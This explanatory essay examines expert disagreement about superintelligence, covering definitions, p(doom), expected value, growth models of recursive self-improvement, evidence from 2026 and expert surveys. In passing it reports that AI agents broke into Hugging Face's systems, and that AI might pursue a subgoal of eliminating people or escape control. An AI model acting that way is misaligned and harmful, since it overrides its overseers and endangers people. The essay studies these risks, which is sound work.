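# Expert Disagreement About Superintelligence: How Confident to Be, and When an Unlikely Outcome Deserves Planning

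## What the dispute is about, and the terms needed to follow it

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build it, how soon it might happen and whether it could end in human extinction. Some of the field's most prominent researchers are on opposing sides. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's counterpart of the Nobel Prize, for the research behind today's AI. Of the three, only LeCun is not deeply concerned about AI's risks, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

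Discussion of what intelligent machines would do to society is about as old as the field of AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, traces it back to Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener in 1950. The subject has recently become part of everyday politics. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) attributes that month's alarm to those two events and counts at least one such wave a year since 2023. Meanwhile, President Trump told the United Nations that the most advanced AI should be called "super intelligence". His usage covers existing systems, while the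 dispute among researchers is about systems that have not been built.

### Superintelligence and AGI

The best-known definition, written by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), describes a superintelligence as a mind of any kind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. Bostrom leaves open how such a mind would work and whether it would be conscious. Genewein and colleagues rule out AlphaGo, which beats everyone at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

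Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence, is AI that matches or beats skilled humans across most cognitive work. Definitions differ on which humans to compare it with. Genewein and colleagues use the median human, while Hendrycks and colleagues, whose definition appears in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), use a well-educated adult. Expert surveys often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* sets a much stricter test, under which AGI must be on sale, outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no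 more than five times the equivalent human labour. AGI could therefore arrive by the median-human standard decades before it meets the Institute's.

Superintelligence is far above any of these. Genewein and colleagues require a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly an entire research field, working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. The system must also do this in perhaps a tenth of the time. Bostrom's wording is less demanding, since a machine could satisfy it by far outclassing every individual expert, even if an organisation of experts could still outperform the machine.

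Evidence about AGI is therefore only partial evidence about superintelligence. Part of the relation is plain logic. Anything that greatly exceeds the best humans also matches skilled ones, so the probability of superintelligence by 2050 cannot be higher than the probability of AGI by 2050. A forecast of AGI puts a ceiling on the forecast of superintelligence and leaves open how far below the ceiling the answer lies. (Even the ceiling fails if the definition of AGI carries extra conditions. A superintelligence that its makers kept in the laboratory, or that cost ten times a human wage, would not count as AGI for the Forecasting Research Institute.)

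Experts disagree about how far below. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human ability, because its owners can copy a digital mind exactly, run it faster and pool what the copies learn. They also accept that progress under current methods may reach its limits by the end of the decade. In September 2026, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, commented on a chart of how much of its own research Anthropic has handed to AI. He argued that delegating tasks is different from automating them, and that automating tasks is different from automating a whole process. He said neither amounts to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a closed loop. He thinks even that loop would not necessarily lead to superintelligence.

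Impressive results in one field should be interpreted with the same care. Genewein and colleagues give the examples of an AI that produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and AI that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. These results are strong evidence about AI's abilities in mathematics and programming, but weaker evidence about its abilities in "virtually all" cognitive work.

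### Five separate claims

Arguments about superintelligence tend to run together five claims that a person can accept or reject one at a time:

1. Possibility: the laws of physics allow superintelligence.
2. Timing: somebody will build it by some stated date.
3. Danger: it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, unrecoverable collapse of humanity's prospects.
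4. Remedy: people can make that catastrophe less likely.
5. Price: making it less likely is worth what it costs.

Somebody who "doesn't believe in superintelligence" may be denying any of these. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that it is possible. "We don't even know if they're possible," Newport (2026) wrote of such machines in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, before turning to timing and arguing that, if they are possible, they are many technical innovations away. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, makes an argument closer to one about the harm of focusing on the idea. In Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he says that the concept is not absurd but belongs to science fiction, and that it does real harm to technology and to young people once it dominates public debate.

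The question of timing needs a further distinction. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that the usual forecasts combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. A critic who shows that the speed is exaggerated has not shown that the direction is wrong.

Experts also describe different kinds of danger. In Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Hinton worries that an AI pursuing an innocent goal may work out intermediate goals for itself, one of which may be to get rid of people. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, thinks the machine would be dangerous even if it stayed an obedient tool, because it would multiply the power of whoever controls it, including people looking for an easy way to kill large numbers of people.

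Hinton and Nielsen agree that superintelligence is possible and dangerous but disagree about the remedy, so calling one a believer and the other a sceptic would miss their dispute. In an October 2026 interview that the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 covered in *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), Hinton argued for a process similar to drug approval, in which developers would have to prove a powerful model's safety to independent assessors before releasing it. Nielsen's argument is a reason not to rely on such a process, since he worries about models that nobody would submit for testing. He says AI systems consist mostly of ideas, so the first perfectly safe superintelligence would teach other groups how to build an unsafe one, and removing safeguards is far easier than creating them. He thinks human choices could make disaster extremely unlikely, but he doubts that technical safety work on individual systems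 is enough.

The best-known experts disagree about how dangerous AI is and what to do about it. Hinton stresses both the danger and the need for a remedy. He joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'We're creating alien beings'*, and in November he repeated to Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, that these "alien beings" could threaten mankind. Bengio worries that society is not ready for what is coming, and told CBS News on 24 November 2026 that "We're racing towards huge dangers". The British computer scientist Stuart Russell emphasises control, which he says humanity is losing, in *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026). LeCun mainly rejects the danger and regards the remedy as ordinary engineering. He told Forlini that the recent incidents were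 "totally preventable" results of badly designed containment. In Seoul on 12 October he called an AI takeover science fiction, and said that with proper safety standards developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor dispute the picture of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal and still count as normal. But Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, makes an exception for a break in the trend such as recursive self-improvement, and by September he was recommending that regulators target exactly that, a precaution he favours despite his scepticism about timing.

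### Credence and expected value

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Somebody with a credence of 0.5 in rain tomorrow thinks rain and no rain are equally likely. People in this debate often quote their p(doom), an informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Hinton puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next few decades at 10 to 20%. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, objects that the figure has no basis in science or research. In *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Hinton replies that he is not making a prediction but trying to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He adds that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

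Huang is right that the number isn't based on past cases, and the difference between 10% and 20% probably means little. But a credence is a degree of belief, not a measured frequency. Other people can use it to judge how seriously to take the speaker's worry, and they would learn much less from "a real possibility."

People who disagree about superintelligence can still give almost the same p(doom), or overall probability of catastrophe. Suppose that only superintelligence could cause the catastrophe. One person gives a 90% chance that somebody builds it this century and a 5% chance of catastrophe if so. Another gives 10% and 50%. Multiplying gives 4.5% for the first and 5% for the second, though they disagree widely about both estimates. It therefore helps to ask for each estimate separately. In *The Problem* (2024), the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute states its view on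 the second directly. Its researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe *if* smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade.

Credences start to guide action once they meet values. The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

$$EV = p_1v_1 + p_2v_2 + \dots + p_nv_n$$

Suppose a family has a $300,000 house and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it to fire in any year. Their expected loss is $300 a year, and insurance costs $400. In cash terms the policy is a bad deal, because an insurer has to charge more than it expects to pay out to stay in business. Most families sensibly buy it anyway, because losing a home is worse than losing the price of the building. If this family would find the loss as bad as paying $600,000 in small amounts over a lifetime, going uninsured has an expected value of 0.001 × (−600,000), or −$600, and the policy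 at −$400 is the better choice. The values in the formula represent how good or bad the outcomes are, and money is only a rough measure of that.

A precaution against extinction is more like a sprinkler than insurance, because insurance pays out after the loss, and after an extinction nobody would be left to collect. If a sprinkler cuts the yearly chance of losing the house from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, it is worth 0.0005 × $600,000, or $300 a year, to this family. If it doesn't work, it is worth nothing, however bad the fire. Remedy therefore has to be considered separately from danger and price, because the value of a precaution depends on how far it lowers the probability of disaster, which can't be worked out from a large p(doom) alone.

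Nielsen finds the idea of p(doom) badly misleading because the outcome depends on what people choose, and he has heard staff at AI companies quote their numbers as if their own choices made no difference. Expected value reasoning also partly answers this objection, because it requires two credences, one for the world with a precaution and one for the world without it, which a single p(doom) does not separate.

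### Unlikely, remote and astronomically small

In ordinary speech, "a tiny chance" can mean almost any probability below about one in twenty. Much of the dispute about planning for superintelligence comes from using one phrase for probabilities that differ by many powers of ten. Three words, each tied to a number, help to distinguish them. The last column of the table gives the expected number of deaths, at each probability, from an event that would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people now alive.

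| Word | Probability | Equivalent run of heads from a fair coin | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 1 in 100 | about 7 | 80 million |
| Remote | 1 in a million | about 20 | 8,000 |
| Astronomically small | 1 in 10²⁰ | about 66 | less than a billionth of one death |

An unlikely catastrophe on this scale is an ordinary subject for public policy. Even if the chance is remote, the expected death toll is high enough that governments would spend money to reduce it, provided that something can be done about it. At a probability of 1 in 10²⁰, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is close to zero, and the risk matters only if it is multiplied by some enormous quantity, such as the number of people who might ever live. Philosophers' doubts about expected value center on cases with such tiny probabilities and enormous stakes. The most famous is Pascal's mugging, in which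 a stranger extracts money with an absurd promise of a vast reward.

Both critics and advocates can confuse small probabilities with astronomically small ones. A critic may dismiss Hinton's warning as a wild bet on a tiny probability, although 10% is ten times the figure for "unlikely". Even if Hinton has overstated the risk a thousandfold, the probability is 1 in 10,000 and the expected toll is 800,000 deaths. He would have to have overstated it by a factor of 10¹⁹ for the probability to be astronomically small. An advocate may defend spending on a 1 in 10²⁰ chance by pointing out that everybody insures their house, although the fire in that comparison was a 1 in 1,000 event and there is a record of past fires.

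Words like "zero" add to the confusion. LeCun says he has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents and is not worried "at all" about extinction. A person might say that with a credence of 1 in 10,000, which most people would ignore in their daily lives, or with one of 1 in 10²⁰. The two sound alike in conversation, but they differ by a factor of 10¹⁶, which matters to a government deciding whether to prepare.

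## The arguments for and against the plausibility of superintelligence

The best-known argument for superintelligence comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In a 1965 article, he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and wanted it to happen. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* quotes him as saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He added the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

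In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each step holds only if there are no "defeaters", such as a war or a ban, that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to build others. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued for a faster transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, probably taking between minutes and a few years.

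These arguments rest on four premises: brains are physical systems, human ability is not the upper limit of intelligence, machines can run faster than brains and share what they learn with their copies, and AI can help build better AI. The first two support the claim that superintelligence is possible. The other two mostly concern how quickly it would follow human-level AI, so a person can reject Good's intelligence explosion and still expect superintelligence to arrive more slowly.

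### Brains are physical systems

Chalmers sees no reason to think the brain is exempt from the physical laws that govern every other organ. If the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and the simulation would be a human-level AI. His second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

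The evolutionary argument is the weaker of the two. Evolution may have needed enormous luck to produce human intelligence, and people would find themselves on a planet where this had happened, however unlikely it was. The argument from the brain doesn't have this problem, because it starts from a working example.

Some philosophers deny that a computer could imitate that example. J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue that human thought goes beyond computation, based on Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Chalmers replies that an artificial mind needn't be a conventional computer. If the brain exploits certain quantum processes, as Penrose thinks, engineers could build something that exploits them too. John Searle objects that a perfect simulation might still understand nothing. Chalmers sets this objection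 aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. Another possibility is that something non-physical steers the brain and cannot be copied. Chalmers is sympathetic to some non-physical accounts of consciousness, but he finds little evidence that anything non-physical steers the brain in this way.

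Yann LeCun's objection is more practical. He has long accepted that machines will surpass people eventually, but he doubts that today's methods will get them there. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) he argued that a capable machine needs a "world model", an internal model that predicts the consequences of actions, which it would learn largely by observation. Making language models bigger would not be enough. In lectures from 2023 he added some arithmetic. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has an independent chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never get back. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is then

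$$P = (1-e)^n$$

If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and one of 10,000 tokens will almost always contain at least one.

The formula is right, but it assumes a system that writes straight through without revising. Current models run the code they write, detect mistakes and start again, so an early error need not ruin the result. This does not refute LeCun's broader point that a machine may need to learn about the physical world in some other way, but that point is a reason to expect superintelligence later, not to think it impossible.

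### Human ability as a ceiling

Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently hit the upper limit of possible intelligence, so there is little reason to expect machines to stop at the human level if they can reach it. But much depends on how people build them. He distinguishes "extendible" methods, which engineers can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems, from methods that only reproduce what already exists. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because improving the process does not produce geniuses. Neither is brain emulation, because improving it only makes the copy more faithful. Machine learning, the method behind today's AI, probably is extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

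The phrase "more intelligent" may not mean anything definite. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but only by comparisons such as the one with the mouse, and nobody has a scale for measuring the gap between a mouse and a physicist. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They count tools as part of human intelligence, so they think the fair comparison is between an AI and people using AI.

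Chalmers responds by dropping the word "intelligence". His argument needs some ability G, perhaps programming, such that systems with more of it can build systems with more still. It also needs increases in G to bring increases in some ability H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If both conditions hold, H explodes along with G. This makes the logic sound, but whether programming ability brings scientific ability, political judgement or wisdom with it is a separate factual question for each. Chalmers calls the extent of these correlations an open question. The definition of superintelligence does not need a single scale either, because one can compare machine and human task by task.

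Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to argue task by task. In slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan separates tasks where people lack computing power, such as chess, from those with intrinsic limits, such as writing, and those where people lack knowledge, such as medical research. He thinks a faster mind wins easily only at the first kind, and that most tasks aren't like chess. He and Kapoor made this testable in their 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They reason that some of the future can't be predicted from any available data, and that skilled teams with simple tools already forecast close to the limit of what is predictable.

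Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that evolution on the savanna never selected for skill at forecasting contests, so there is no reason to expect people to be near the limit of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor think this misses the point, because modern forecasters owe their skill to training, data and tools that people on the savanna didn't have.

The evidence since then is mixed. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reported a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The prediction has therefore held so far, but the professionals' lead fell from 20 points per question in spring 2025 to 0.26 in summer 2026. Whether the bots now stay level or pull ahead will be good evidence for or against a limit. The prediction about persuasion looks weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues' *AI systems out-persuade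 expert humans* (June 2026) found that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity costs the giver money, although few donors would say they had acted against their own interests.

### Speed, copying and shared learning

A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip runs through billions of cycles in the same time. Bostrom emphasized this difference, and Genewein and colleagues add that AI systems can be copied exactly, which is impossible with an exceptional scientist like Einstein.

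Chalmers describes how speed could feed on itself. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once human-level AIs do that work, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

Mathematically, speed becomes infinite after four years. Physical limits would stop the process well before that, but Chalmers thinks human brains are far from those limits, which leaves a lot of room for improvement beyond them. He also distinguishes speed from intelligence, since an ordinary chemist who thought a thousand times faster would just have the same ideas sooner.

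A harder question about copying is whether a thousand copies of one researcher could do as much research as a thousand different researchers. The companies' plans depend on the answer. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), Dean Ball predicted that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow within a year or two from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it software running around the clock.

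When Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson shared a draft of *Rebooting the Singularity*, a defence of the intelligence explosion, a critic pointed out that asking five copies of ChatGPT for research ideas does not make the ideas five times as good. The critic argued that a company staffed by clones of one engineer would likewise have all her blind spots and nobody to argue with. The reply used the example of an imaginary star engineer, Ava, whose copies could retrain, specialise and work on different problems. A company that hires real people draws on a limited pool of talent, so each new engineer is on average further below Ava's standard.

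Both sides are right about some kinds of work. A thousand copies of an AI system can run a thousand experiments at once, and most AI research consists of running experiments. The copies would help much less with a problem that needs one unusual idea, because they may all fail to have it for the same reason.

### AI that helps to build better AI

Good's argument depends most on this last premise. Chalmers calls the crucial assumption the "proportionality thesis": an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A simple equation shows what happens if the assumption is true, too modest or too generous. Let *I* be the level of AI ability, and let it grow at the rate

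$$\frac{dI}{dt} = cI^k$$

The constant *c* sets the initial pace. The exponent *k* measures how strongly present ability feeds back into further progress. Starting from *I* = 1, the solution for any *k* other than 1 is

$$I(t) = \left[1 + (1-k)ct\right]^{\frac{1}{1-k}}$$

and for *k* = 1 it is ordinary exponential growth, $I(t) = e^{ct}$. When *k* is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at time 1/((*k* − 1)*c*), and ability becomes infinite at that date. When *k* is below 1, growth continues for ever, but each further doubling takes longer than the last. The table uses *c* = 0.5 per year, an arbitrary choice that makes ability grow at an initial rate of 50% a year in every row.

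| *k* | Type of growth | Years to a tenfold gain | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Explosive, infinite after 2 years | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1.1 | Explosive, infinite after 20 years | 4.1 | 10 |
| 1 | Exponential | 4.6 | 14 |
| 0.9 | Slower than exponential | 5.2 | 20 |
| 0.5 | Much slower | 8.6 | 122 |
| 0 | A constant amount each year | 18 | 1,998 |

Nothing physical grows without limit, so the equation must stop applying at some point before the infinities. It is more useful to compare 1.1 with 0.9. In theory only the first produces an explosion, yet the two reach a tenfold gain about a year apart. For anybody planning for the next decade, whether *k* is close to 1 or far below it matters more than which side of 1 it is on. Even the slow rows reach superintelligence eventually, so returns would have to fall faster than in any of them for progress to stop short of it. Chalmers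 describes such a case, in which a 10% improvement in one generation of machines leads to 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, so that the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

Bostrom's version fits the same equation. He calculates the rate of improvement by dividing "optimisation power", the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving a system, by "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement requires. If the system supplies its own effort in proportion to its ability and recalcitrance stays constant, *k* is 1. Bostrom also considers recalcitrance that falls as ability rises, which makes *k* equal to 2. In his example, ability increases a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

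In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that these growth assumptions are far too generous. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that it would then rapidly surpass it. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields slowed. Using AI to do the research won't help, he argues, because the remaining discoveries are harder to find.

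Thorstad also warns against assuming that past growth will continue. A well-known model from 1960 projected that the human population, which was then growing explosively, would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad finds that the evidence offered for the proportionality thesis comes down to one example, Chalmers's observation that Turing was only somewhat more able than an average person and yet helped to invent the computer. That example comes from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available.

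Thorstad's case against Bostrom's *k* = 2 is persuasive. Keeping transistor counts doubling every two years (the trend known as Moore's law) took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, but Bostrom supported *k* = 2 by assuming that roughly constant effort had kept computing power doubling.

But the same figures support Thorstad's argument less than they seem to. Research became eighteen times harder over those 43 years, while doubling every two years multiplied the number of transistors by about three million. If chips had supplied the research effort themselves, a thousandfold improvement in chips would have needed to yield only about four times as much effort to maintain the pace, and any more would have quickened it. Falling research productivity therefore does not by itself put *k* below 1. That depends on whether research effort grows faster than research gets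 harder.

Thorstad replies that computing power isn't intelligence. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. If research ability followed the same pattern, a thousandfold increase in chips might well yield less than the necessary fourfold increase in effort. But some of this pattern comes from the choice of scale. In chess's Elo system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score ten times as many points as that opponent. Gaining 400 rating points every decade is linear growth in rating, but it multiplies the player's odds against any fixed opponent by ten each decade, which is exponential growth. Chalmers admits that any measure of intelligence that produces an explosion can be rescaled into one that doesn't, so *k* has no definite value until someone specifies what *I* measures.

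More chips also run more copies, even if no copy is any cleverer, so the argument depends on whether a thousand Avas are worth a thousand researchers. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson think they approximately are. On that assumption, growth speeds up if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the software's performance, and slows down if it does less. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, they cite one estimate for linear programming, a standard method for allocating resources, with a 90% interval of 0.82 to 2.42 doublings of performance for each doubling of effort. Most of that range favours an explosion, but part of it implies slowing growth, and linear programming is a much narrower subject than AI. They also separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version has better support and is nearly as worrying for safety. The table supports them on safety,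 since a machine ten times as capable as the best researchers would be alarming enough without a further factor of a hundred.

### Experiments, factories and institutions

The growth equation leaves out laboratories, factories, regulators and customers, which Narayanan and Kapoor think set the pace of progress. They divide the path of a technology into the invention of a method, its development into products, early use, and the slow adaptation of organisations and laws, and they see a speed limit at each stage. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, they argue that self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence, because an AI cannot overcome obstacles in the outside world by redesigning itself. Adoption can be slow even after a technology is available. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users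 used them on a given day. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although it is widely known to need replacing.

AI development may depend on real-world experience and construction that are slow to complete. Self-driving cars took decades, partly because they had to drive to improve. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, adds that companies keep much valuable knowledge secret and never write down much of the rest, so no model can learn it by reading. Thorstad points out that if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Chip factories cost billions and take years to build, and an AI that thinks faster still has to wait for them.

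This is a good argument about how quickly AI will change the economy. It is a weaker argument against superintelligence, because a system inside one company's data centre could exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive work before any hospital had adopted it. Some cognitive work also needs very little from the outside world. A mathematician needs no laboratory, and a programmer can test a program on the computer used to write it. AI research is in between, since its experiments run on computers but need many of them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

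Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to superintelligence was human choice. People might lose interest in building such machines, or governments might forbid them. When he discussed this with staff and cadets at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that their government would not try to stop their development, because a foreign power would then build them first.

### The evidence from 2026

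On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes his account that Claude was far ahead of him towards the end.

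The result is most directly relevant to whether human ability is a ceiling. The world's best mathematicians had worked on the problem for 167 years, so it is hard to argue that people were already near the limit of mathematical ability. The result also counts against the strongest reading of LeCun's objection. By his formula, a 17-million-line proof would have less than a one in ten million chance of being right, even with an error rate of one in a million per line. The proof is right because a program rejects every faulty step, so an AI can make any number of mistakes along the way without them ending up in the proof.

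But most cognitive work can't be checked by a program. No program can check a foreign policy or a diagnosis, and one can seldom check a theory in biology until somebody has done the experiment. The proof also doesn't show how far other abilities increase with mathematical ability, which is Chalmers's question about G and H. It isn't evidence about the growth exponent either, because proving a theorem is a different task from designing a better prover.

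The relevant evidence on how much AI contributes to its own development comes from inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed tracking how much of the company's AI research and development AI itself performs. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of that work in August, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so the exact number deserves less trust than the upward trend.

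By Thorstad's arithmetic, if the 26% of the work took no time and the rest went on as before, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If the share were 90%, it would go ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. Most of the acceleration would come from automating the last few per cent, which are probably the hardest to automate. Claude also helps with work that it does not lead, so the true effect in August may have been larger. The figure is good evidence that AI can help to build better AI, but it is little evidence about whether the improvements will compound.

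Claims about self-improvement also depend on what the term means. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that "in the broadest sense" it was already happening, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. In that sense it has been happening for years. Eric Drexler, in AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, gives the example of software that calculates how a neural network should adjust itself, which researchers once had to work out by hand for each type of network. He sees many specialised tools automating one step after another, with no single machine rewriting itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy. The company wrote that it had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable. It also reported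 that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025.

Google DeepMind's experience suggests that an eightfold increase in code need not mean an eightfold increase in progress. The company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Thorstad and Narayanan would expect such steady progress if writing code had never been the main bottleneck.

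Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He meant AI that helps to build its successors, which is closer to Hubinger's broad sense than to full autonomy. His remark may reflect a real change since October or a looser use of the term. Both accounts could also be accurate. If each advance takes more research effort than the one before, as Thorstad argues, AI could be supplying the extra effort a laboratory needs to keep a steady pace. AI's contribution would then be large even though progress was not speeding up. To tell these explanations apart, a laboratory would have to compare its progress with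 and without AI's help while keeping staff and computing power the same.

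## What surveys of experts show

Neither theory nor the laboratories' own figures settle how fast AI will improve, so people on both sides of the dispute have long appealed to what experts expect. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the median expert gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. They surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, including people at a conference on AGI. Those delegates were much more likely to reply (64% did, against 31% overall) and expected the machines sooner, so the results may underrepresent the views of less enthusiastic researchers.

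### Etzioni's poll and the reply

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent a question to 193 of its fellows, researchers with long records of achievement in the field, on behalf of Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows answered. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never.

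Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that experts do not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity.

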